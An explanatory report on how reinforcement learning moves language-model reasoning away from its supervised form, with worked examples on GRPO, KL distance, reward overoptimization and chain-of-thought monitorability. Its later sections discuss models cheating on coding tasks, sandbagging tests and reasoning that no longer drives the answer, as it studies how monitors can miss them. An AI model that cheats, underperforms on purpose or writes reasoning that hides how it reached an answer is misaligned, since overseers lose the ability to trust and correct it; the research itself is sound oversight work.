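# How reasoning drifts from its supervised form as reinforcement learning grows longer and larger

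## What drift from supervised reasoning means, and how the amount of training is measured

Large language models that work on mathematics, code and other multi-step problems usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers commonly shape this reasoning in two stages. They first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked examples and so teaches it a layout, such as stating a plan and then carrying out each step. This layout is the supervised reasoning form. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems itself and an algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer or result. When a fixed rule computes this score, by comparing the answer with a known one or by running tests on a program, the method is usually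 called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Drift is any measurable departure of a model's reasoning from its supervised form. An outcome reward does not check for that form, so after RL a model may keep it, lose it, or keep only its appearance. Whether longer and larger runs worsen this loss of form is an open question. Erosion is drift in which approved steps disappear, or are still written but no longer guide the answer. It can continue while task scores rise, so a developer who watches only the scores will miss it. Training collapse, by contrast, is a sudden failure of a run in which task scores fall.

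### From worked examples to outcome rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the two-stage recipe. For R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of "cold-start" examples in a conversational style of thinking, trained a model on them, and then ran RL on that model. A sister model, R1-Zero, skipped the supervised stage because the company suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used a far smaller supervised stage in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, training on between 2 and 512 worked traces from a stronger model before starting RLVR.

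*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) organises its survey of the field around one formula that covers both supervised fine-tuning and RL. Each update is an average over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each token contributes a change that would make that token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token of every example. In RL, the tokens come from the model's own attempts, and the coefficient depends on the reward. Supervised fine-tuning therefore makes the words of a plan more likely whenever they appear in an example, while RL does so only when they appear in an attempt that scored well.

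A simple word problem illustrates the possible outcomes. Mia buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives away 5. How many does she have left? The answer is 19. Suppose the supervised examples taught the model to name the operations it needs and then write out each one.

| Trace | What the model writes | Drift? | Erosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Plan: find the total, then subtract the pens given away. 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. | No | No |
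| Skipping | Plan: find the total, then subtract the pens given away. 24 − 5 = 19. | Yes | Yes: a taught step has gone |
| Detour | Plan: find the total, then subtract the pens given away. Three full packs make 18, and one pen is left of the fourth: 19. | Yes | Yes: the plan is on the page, but the answer comes by another route |
| Shorthand | tot,−gv. 4p6>24. g5>19. | Yes | No, while the plan and both steps are still there and still lead to the answer |

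An outcome reward scores all four traces the same. The shorthand trace is the arguable case because anyone who knows the shorthand can recover the plan and both calculations, but other readers cannot tell whether the trace still contains them.

### How one update changes text that nobody grades

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the update rule that DeepSeek later used for R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round runs as follows.

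1. The current model writes several traces for the same question. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question and R1 sampled 16.
2. A scorer marks each final answer. Under RLVR a rule might give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each mark with the group: A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). The result, A, is the trace's advantage.
4. Every token of the trace takes that advantage as its coefficient. A positive value makes all those tokens more likely, and a negative value makes them less likely.

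Suppose the group consists of the four pen traces, but the planned trace contains a slip, 4 × 6 = 26, and ends in 21. The marks are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the planned trace gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58. Although nobody graded the reasoning text, the update lowers the probability of everything in the planned trace, including the sound plan and the habit of writing out the multiplication. It also raises the probability of the skipping, the detour and the shorthand in the other traces.

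Over thousands of groups, chance differences largely cancel out, and the form of reasoning that more often ends in a right answer becomes more common. An outcome reward therefore strengthens planning if it helps, but does nothing to preserve it if it makes no difference to the answer. When all the traces in a group are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) drop such questions from the calculation in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

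Other pressures can act on ungraded text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues point out that a length penalty, or the need to fit the reasoning into a limited window, encourages the model to compress it, and that ordinary language can be compressed much further. They add that random noise in the updates could slowly shift the wording by itself.

Developers have some ways to limit drift. They can reward individual reasoning steps, as in the process supervision described in *DeepSeekMath*, where a second model scores each step so that different parts of one trace can receive different advantages. They can clip each update, which limits how much a single round changes a token's probability. They can also subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model that is usually the supervised version. The penalty's coefficient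 was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in R1, while Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out, as other teams had in reports on large-scale training.

### Steps, distance and compute

"More training" can mean more update steps, more distance from the starting model or more computation. Steps are the easiest to count. *DeepSeek-R1* defines a step as a single policy update, and R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. But the number of traces per step varies, from 512 for R1-Zero to 768 in the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues and 1,024 for DeepSeekMath. A step also moves the model further when the learning rate is higher.

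Distance usually means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from an earlier one:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to an output y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. With the natural logarithm, the distance is in nats. Suppose the supervised model writes out the multiplication in 90% of its traces and skips it in 10%, and after RL the split is 50/50. If we treat these as the only two outcomes, the distance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. The distance depends on the order of the two models, and swapping them in the formula gives 0.37 nats.

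No training run can sum over every possible text, so GRPO estimates the figure from the tokens it samples. For each token, it computes ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference policy's probability for that token divided by the current model's. In the example, this gives 0.21 for a trace that writes out the step and 0.81 for one that skips it, which again average 0.51.

KL doesn't show what kind of change has occurred. A model that went from 90/10 to 50/50 between "19 pens" and "nineteen pens" would also be 0.51 nats from its start, even though its reasoning hadn't changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make this point more generally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of the stage at which a higher score on a proxy reward goes with a lower value of what the proxy stands for. Some changes add KL without affecting the reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter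 behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, though they found clean trends within one method. KL also depends on which earlier model is used as the zero point, and R1's developers replaced the reference policy every 400 steps.

RL compute is the total computation spent generating traces and learning from them. For a model with N parameters, the usual estimate is about 2N arithmetic operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on it, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8N for each token that a model both generates and trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2N for running the reference policy over the same token, for a total of 10N. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts sampled tokens and trained tokens separately, because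 a run doesn't have to train on every token it samples.

For a model of 8 billion parameters and 512 traces of 4,000 tokens each, one step at 8N operations per token takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. With traces of 16,000 tokens, it takes four times as many. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, so within a single run a late step can take several times as many operations as an early one.

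Two runs with the same number of steps can therefore differ in both compute and distance from the supervised model. For example, if two 1,000-step runs start from the same supervised model, and one has short traces and a strong KL penalty while the other has long traces and no penalty, the second uses several times the compute. It will probably also end much further from the start, since Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Khatri and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps in 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), but trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its parameters for each token, for 7,100 steps in about 50,000. GPU-hours are an imprecise unit, since they include time in which processors sit idle.

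The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between runs. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared runs with 5 and with 64 sampled traces per question. The runs with 64 learned faster per step, but the runs with 5 were ahead per unit of compute early in training, after which the gap narrowed or closed. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) argues that papers should report total compute and how it is divided among model size, sampling, updating and feedback, because at a fixed total a larger model leaves compute for fewer updates or fewer traces. Without this breakdown, a plot of drift against compute is hard to interpret.

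### What each measure of the reasoning captures

Form adherence is the most direct measure of drift. A checker counts the traces that contain a plan and every step the plan names. It detects the skipping trace, but it detects the detour only if it also compares the plan with the operations that follow. DeepSeek's format reward for R1-Zero was a very crude check of this type. It tested whether the reasoning was between the right pair of tags, so all four pen traces could pass it.

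Legibility is how easily a human or another model can read and follow the text. *DeepSeek-R1* used a simple proxy, the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, and added it to the reward, which slightly reduced performance. The shorthand would score lower on this measure, but the skipping trace and the detour would not, because they are in plain English. Legibility can therefore stay high even after considerable erosion.

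Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes. Guan and colleagues stress that it depends on the monitor as well as the model, so accurate reasoning in French is unmonitorable if the monitor cannot read French. Monitorability does not require the text to match the model's internal process. Their score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 coding tasks, and a monitor reading the chains of thought flags 16 of the 20 cheats and clears 72 of the 80 honest attempts. The true positive rate is 0.8 and the true negative rate is 0.9, so g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

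g-mean² was chosen because RL changes how often a behaviour occurs. If the model cheated on only 20 tasks in 1,000 and the monitor kept the same two rates, g-mean² would still be 0.72, but the common F1 score would fall from 0.73 to 0.24 even though the monitor was no worse.

The process evaluations come closest to testing for the supervised form among the tests that Guan and colleagues built. Experts listed the possible solution paths for mathematics and physics problems, and the monitor looks for evidence of one of them in traces that reach the right answer. Here g-mean² reduces to the true positive rate, because a wrong answer does not show that the model left the path. Any listed path counts, though, so a model could abandon its taught plan entirely with no loss of monitorability. For example, the detour through three full packs is a valid solution and would pass.

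Causal importance measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the chain of thought short after each token, force the model to answer immediately, and compare the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain. They call the average difference Causal Importance of Reasoning. A value near zero means that the model's answer was already fixed before it reasoned. Because the test covers the chain as a whole, the detour could score well, since the answer depends on the 18 and the 1, though not on the plan. Easy questions distort the score downward. A capable model can solve the pen problem without writing anything, so even the planned trace might score near zero.

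Their companion measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, removes the answer from the chain and checks whether a second model gives the same answer with and without seeing the question. It is lenient by design, so "24 − 5" passes even if the multiplication is missing. On matrix puzzles, Yu and colleagues saw both scores fall while accuracy rose, as the chains shrank to high-level plans or partial restatements of the task. Nobody had taught the model a form of reasoning before these runs, so although the change looks a lot like erosion, the result is strictly about causal importance and sufficiency.

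### Four views and two disputed points

Few studies track a taught plan through a long RL run, and most of the evidence on drift comes from these related measures. There are four competing explanations of drift. The first is that it grows with distance from the starting model. The second is that most of the change happens early and then levels off. The third is that the content of the reward matters more than the length of training, and the fourth is that the largest runs erode supervised reasoning that survives in smaller ones. They differ on whether steps, distance or compute best predicts drift, and on whether the erosion is gradual or abrupt.

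## The case that drift grows with distance from the starting model

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model many habits, including the form of its reasoning. On the first of the four views, RL moves the model steadily away from its starting point, and habits that the reward does not support gradually disappear. The model would then keep most of the supervised form after a short run but little of it after a long one. Developers could limit this drift by stopping early or by penalising distance from the starting model.

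Information theory gives this view some support. By Pinsker's inequality, if a model is K nats from its start, the share of its traces with any given property can have changed by at most √(K/2). A model 0.02 nats away can have lost the plan in at most 10% of its traces, and a model 0.5 nats away in at most half. A small enough distance therefore guarantees little drift, but a large distance doesn't prove that much drift has occurred. Beyond 2 nats, the limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The view therefore also depends on evidence that models do lose what the reward leaves out, most of which comes from a related problem.

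### Overoptimization against a learned reward

Gao and colleagues studied RL from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. This reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Checking it against real people throughout training would take a great many ratings, so the researchers replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results. The language model had already been fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, so the researchers were measuring distance from a supervised model.

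They optimised using both RL with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GRPO was developed from, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distance from the starting model under best-of-n is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, so even the best of 60,000 answers is only about 10 nats away.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on climbing. One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was far higher, at 0.90 against 0.23, but its gold score was −0.34. Single questions are erratic, and the best of 30,000 answers to the same riddle had a good gold score again. Averaged over many questions, the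 results formed clean curves. With d = √KL, the fits were:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly distance reduces R. For RL, α was almost the same for every proxy, while β decreased smoothly with proxy size.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0.4 shows the shape of the RL curve. These round numbers are illustrative, not fitted.

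| KL distance (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The gold score declines smoothly after its peak. At twice the peak's KL, the model has lost less than a tenth of its gain, and the score doesn't return to its starting value until KL is more than seven times what it was at the peak. That point is always at about 2.7 times the peak value of d, whatever α and β are. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. A run whose gold score peaked at step 1,000 would therefore lose the whole gain by about step 2,700.

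Some of this smoothness comes from the formula, which Gao and colleagues chose after trying several. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. They also caution that the trends may not hold for models that, unlike theirs, are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

The size of the language model had little effect. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that distance from the starting model matters more than model size.

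The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without a KL penalty. A stronger penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run early would have done. This result may be sensitive to the training settings. If the same held for the form of the reasoning, a penalty would preserve it only to the extent that the model moved less.

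### How far the pattern extends

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. These methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased. With the loosest limits on distance, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

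The RL formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, did about as well. The evidence for a rise and a smooth fall is therefore stronger than for either exact formula. Model size mattered more here than in the earlier work. The smallest model moved further from the starting model under the same penalty and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with one of the three methods.

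Two other results from Rafailov and colleagues bear more directly on form. In the usual version of this training, the starting model has learned the preferred answers by supervised fine-tuning. Those answers become less probable during the later training, and win rates at first improved as the models moved away from them. The team also tested how much of the change in an answer's probability its length alone could explain. Length explained more in the smallest model and when the limit on distance was tight. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on simple features of the text. If a reasoning layout is also a simple feature, a tight limit on distance might not keep it from changing, though they didn't test this.

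Where the peak falls depends on how good the reward is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a model can usefully move when its proxy has learned from M comparisons. In a simplified setting where gold rewards follow a bell curve, they proved an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers, K is the distance allowed, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to the prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the limit rises with √K, as in the early part of the curves Gao and colleagues fitted. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

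Aouad and colleagues tested the second term with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels were free of noise, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score each proxy could deliver. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally well. Both formulas grow slowly. For example, √(ln M) rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, and they list tests on policies trained against the proxy as future work.

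Gao and colleagues had reached a compatible conclusion. They calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run would raise the gold score at every distance. In these studies, distance is therefore harmful because it leads the model to produce outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately.

### From answer quality to reasoning form

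The three studies measured the quality of answers, through gold scores and win rates, and not the form of the reasoning. A summary can get worse while its layout stays the same.

RLVR also lacks the main cause of the decline, which is that a learned reward model gives high scores to some bad answers and optimisation steers the policy towards them. A rule that checks whether the final answer matches the known one makes few such mistakes. For correctness, an exact rule is like a reward model trained on unlimited data, so there is no reason to expect task scores to peak and fall in the same way. Code tests are easier to cheat, however, and rewards that conflict with the reasoning text raise separate problems.

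Despite these differences, the model could come to plan less for a similar reason. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to features that correlate with quality near the starting model but not further away. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model will score longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps. Similarly, planning and right answers go together near the supervised model because the worked examples contained both, but further away the model may reach right answers without a plan. How much form it then loses depends on how often unplanned traces succeed, and this loss can be calculated for an ideal training run.

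### How much drift the reward requires

Suppose the reference policy is the supervised model, and training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL distance from it. This β is the coefficient of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β in the fitted curves. The quantity to maximise is:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The best possible policy follows in three steps.

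1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one trace to another cannot help. The marginal value of probability, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every trace.
2. Solving for π gives π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In short, π\* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).
3. For two traces a and b, Z cancels: π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

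If a and b earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the supervised model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) treat a related property as a defect. They argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards tend to produce a target that concentrates its probability and loses diversity. A rare solution stays rare unless it earns a higher reward than a common one. The same property protects a taught form that starts out common, so the claim that RL erases whatever the reward ignores is false for this optimum. In the pen example, the four correct traces earn the same reward, so the ideal optimum leaves their proportions unchanged.

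If the reward is 0 or 1 and the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, wrong traces lose all their probability and right ones keep their relative odds, so the optimum is the supervised model with its failures filtered out. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all models that always succeed, this filtered model is the closest in KL to the supervised model. It also proves that, under simplifying conditions, policy-gradient RL converges to the closest always-successful policy it can represent, even without a penalty.

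If the supervised model succeeds with probability p, filtering multiplies the probability of every correct trace by 1/p. The log ratio in the KL formula is then −ln p for each correct trace, so the average, which is the distance to the filtered model, is also −ln p. The distance to certain success is 0.49 nats from a 61% success rate and 4.6 nats from 1%.

Two invented cases show what this does to form. In both, the supervised model follows its plan in 90% of traces.

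Suppose that on an ordinary problem 90% of the model's traces follow the taught form and start with a plan. Traces with a plan succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 70% of the time. Correct traces with a plan are then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the total, and correct traces without one are 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. After filtering for correct answers, the share with a plan is 0.54/0.61, or 88.5%. The model's success rate has risen from 61% to 100%, while the share of its traces that follow the taught form has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points.

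Suppose 90% of traces on a hard problem follow a plan and succeed 0.1% of the time, while the other 10% succeed 5% of the time. Correct traces that follow a plan then make up 0.09% of all traces, and correct traces that don't make up 0.5%. After filtering for correct answers, about 15% of the remaining traces follow a plan.

| Problem | Penalty β | Success after training | Traces that follow the plan | Distance (nats) |
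|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | near 0 | 100% | 88.5% | 0.49 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 47% | 55% | 1.7 |
| Hard | near 0 | 100% | 15% | 5.1 |

In the middle row, the penalty is strong enough to preserve some of the form on the hard problem, but it also keeps success below half of what is possible. This effect resembles the early stopping that Gao and colleagues observed.

Along the ideal path, drift therefore grows with distance, by an amount that depends on the gap in success rate between the two ways of reasoning. If there is no gap, the reward requires no drift in the plan, however low the initial success rate is and however far the model has to move.

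For a model that always succeeds, the total distance from the starting model is exactly −ln p, the minimum needed for success, plus the distance from the filtered model. If such a model were 20 nats from its start on the ordinary problem, about 19.5 of them would be beyond the 0.49 needed for success. That extra distance could come from rewording alone, but it could also include the loss of the plan, since cutting the plan-following share from 88.5% to 10% takes as little as 1.6 nats.

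### What real training adds

The filtered model is an ideal that assumes training can pick out the right traces within each way of reasoning. A real model may be unable to do this, because it can't predict which plan will contain a slip. In the extreme case, it can only choose whether to plan, and can't become more accurate either way. The best policy on the ordinary problem then depends heavily on the penalty. The plan-following share falls from 90% to about 42% with the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, and to practically zero with the 0.001 from *DeepSeek-R1*. These figures are rough, because GRPO rescales its rewards, but they show that a ten-point gap in accuracy can eliminate a plan that the first calculation preserved. The plan also disappears at a distance of only 2.3 nats. Real training presumably lies between the two extremes, and a model that has stopped improving within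 its taught form would be closer to the second.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, provide some evidence on how well the ideal formula describes actual runs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on two small tasks: choosing the next of eight safety tests, and choosing the next checkpoint in a twelve-step physics solution. They measured how often the model moved from each step to each other step, before and after training, and compared the changes with those that exponential reweighting predicts. The correlation was 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics task. To match the size of the changes, they had to assume a penalty 3 to 3.5 times as strong as the nominal one, so the runs moved less than the formula predicts at the nominal penalty.

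This is one of the few tests of the formula on a model's choice of steps. However, the reward depended on the step chosen, not the outcome, and Song and Zhu did not track a form the model had learned from examples. They also refreshed the reference policy between rounds, which in the ideal case divides the effective penalty by the number of rounds.

Real updates don't preserve odds exactly either. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, without determining how tied outputs share it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-return objective itself, which a KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove.

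If a model picks among a few complete traces and training follows the exact gradient, each trace's logit changes in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − average reward). Of two correct traces, the more common one therefore gains faster. On the ordinary problem, this favours traces with a plan, because correct answers with a plan outnumber those without one by almost eight to one. On the hard problem, it favours traces without a plan, which supply more than five of every six correct answers. So the starting mix of traces can push a run towards the form taught by supervision or away from it.

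Noise adds movement in no particular direction. A group of 16 traces on the ordinary problem contains between one and two unplanned traces on average, so whether they look better or worse than the planned ones is a matter of chance. On the hard problem, about 91% of such groups contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from them. Hard problems therefore contribute little until a run is long enough to produce a few right answers, or until practice on other problems has raised the success rate. This delay is perhaps the best argument for expecting drift to grow with training, because more of the learning in a longer run comes from problems on which the taught form does badly.

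The network also uses the same parameters for every problem. The ideal optimum would keep the plan in 88.5% of traces on one problem and 15% on the other, but a network that learns to drop the plan on hard problems may also drop it on ordinary ones, where the reward gave no reason to.

One result counts against the strongest version of this view. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Its scores barely changed, although nothing in the reward protected those abilities. Supervised fine-tuning to the same performance on the new task caused substantial losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

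This seems to be because RL learns from the model's own output. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed the negative updates for wrong answers, RL still moved the model much less than training on outside examples did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the lower rate of forgetting to the use of the model's own data rather than to KL regularisation. Both results concern old abilities, and a model can keep those while changing how it writes out its reasoning. Still, they make it harder to argue that long RL gradually removes everything it doesn't reward.

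The usual KL penalty is also poorly suited to preserving a taught form of reasoning. Most RL methods use KL(π ‖ π_ref), where dropping a plan that appeared in 90% of traces adds at most 2.3 nats if nothing else changes. At a coefficient of 0.04, that is a penalty of 0.09, which a rise of about nine percentage points in success would offset. Under the reverse order, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the penalty would be infinite because the trained model would give zero probability to traces that the starting model produces. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) tested penalties calculated on samples from the initial policy. On mathematics and database queries, the trained models kept a broader range of solutions and also became more accurate. The study measured coverage of solutions, not adherence to a taught form, but its results suggest that the limits of the penalty in the study by Gao and colleagues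 may not apply to every penalty on distance.

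## The case that most change comes early and then levels off

On the second view, RL changes the model's reasoning mostly in the first few hundred steps, rather than steadily throughout the run. The reasoning becomes more informative during that period and then changes little, however long the run continues. A developer who was satisfied with the reasoning at step 300 would therefore have little reason to worry about step 3,000.

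The early improvement is plausible because RL on final answers is in effect a search for chains of thought that help the model succeed. Guan and colleagues point out that if mentioning a fact helps the model earn reward, it should learn to mention that fact more often. If nobody scores the reasoning, hiding the fact earns no extra reward. Most of the evidence for this view concerns monitorability, which is only an indirect sign of whether the model still follows its plan.

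### How a hint becomes a monitorability score

Many of the tests behind this evidence add something to a question and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence. For example, a tester could give a model the pen problem twice, once unchanged and once with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 29.

Suppose the model answers 29 in 20% of its attempts without the note and in 80% with it. If the note never puts the model off that answer, it must account for at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or 75% of the cases in which the model saw the note and answered 29. Nobody can tell which traces make up the 75%, so the test only requires the monitor to flag at least that share. If the monitor flags 45%, its true positive rate counts as 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Suppose it also correctly clears 90% of the traces written without the note, and 90% of those that saw the note but reached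 another answer. Then:

g-mean² = 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.54

A trace can do well on this test without containing a plan. "Prof says 29. I get 19. Go with 29" shows that the note influenced the answer. A tidy trace that plans to find the total and then add 5 does not show this, even though it has the layout that the supervised examples taught. Monitorability could therefore rise during training while the taught layout disappears.

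### Two frontier runs at OpenAI

Guan and colleagues ran their monitorability evaluations on checkpoints from two large OpenAI training runs, which produced early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, average monitorability rose considerably in the first steps and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked fall midway through the Codex Max run. They concluded that RL does not meaningfully degrade monitorability at OpenAI's current scale, but stressed that two runs are too few and that the question needs more thorough study. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), adds that significantly larger RL runs could still harm monitorability. The December 2025 abstract included the conclusion about RL, but the ICML abstract left it out, possibly just for space.

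The fall in the Codex Max run counts against this view. A developer who checked the reasoning after the early rise, and assumed it would stay the same, would have missed the fall.

In both runs, monitorability mostly moved with the number of tokens the model spent on thinking. Guan and colleagues also found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. The early rise might therefore mean only that the models wrote more, with each sentence no more informative than before. But length can't account for every change, because when OpenAI deliberately rewarded obscure reasoning in a separate experiment, monitorability kept falling after the length had stabilised.

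Most evaluations of o3 followed the average trend, but monitorability fell on three of the simpler, more artificial ones. Two of them add hints to multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from a mathematics set called DAFT. Guan and colleagues think these scores fell because o3 came to write less on such questions. The third tests for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In this test, the model reads that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects. By the time the score fell, this warning was barely changing the model's behaviour, which left few real cases to detect. Guan and colleagues suspect that the result is mostly noise and say that they probably need to revise their threshold for including such cases.

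A few losses like these may not show up in an average. If 21 equally weighted tests each gain 0.05 and three each lose 0.30, the average rises by less than 0.01. A developer tracking the average would see almost no change, even though monitorability had dropped sharply on three tests.

The two hint tests are informative about erosion because they use questions that o3 could evidently answer with less reasoning, and a taught plan would probably disappear first on such questions. Yu and colleagues' measures of causal importance and sufficiency provide some support for this. They trained a second set of models to do the same tasks without a chain of thought. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the two sets differed in final accuracy by only about 0.05 on average. Where either measure ended high, the models that reasoned did better by 0.18. Across tasks, gains in accuracy had no significant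 correlation with gains in causal importance (ρ = 0.17, p = 0.31). RL can evidently improve a model's answers on some tasks without the model using its reasoning.

### Eight hundred steps in two small models

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give a more detailed account of the timing. They started with Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both of which had already learned to write long chains of thought from supervised examples. They then trained the models with RL, using GRPO for 800 steps, with 16 traces per question and at most 4,096 tokens per trace. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for putting the reasoning between the right tags.

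They ran this training separately on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, in which the model must obey constraints that a program can check. They also ran it on all four kinds of data together, and on the first three together. A separate language model then acted as the monitor, mostly on hint tests like the one above.

| Training data | Gain in g-mean², steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 | Share of total gain in first 300 steps |
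|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 | 63% |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 | 85% |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 | 73% |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 | 100%, then a loss |

The gains are averages across the two models and across tests in science, code and general knowledge. The early figure is the largest improvement over the starting model within the first 300 steps, and the late figure is measured from that peak.

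Every kind of data produced most of its gain in the first 300 steps, which supports this view. But the combined data produced 63% of its gain in those steps, which made up 37.5% of the run, so its gain was only moderately front-loaded. That gain then slowed from 0.05 per 100 steps to about 0.02, but had not stopped by the end of the run. Only the mathematics and science runs levelled off or declined.

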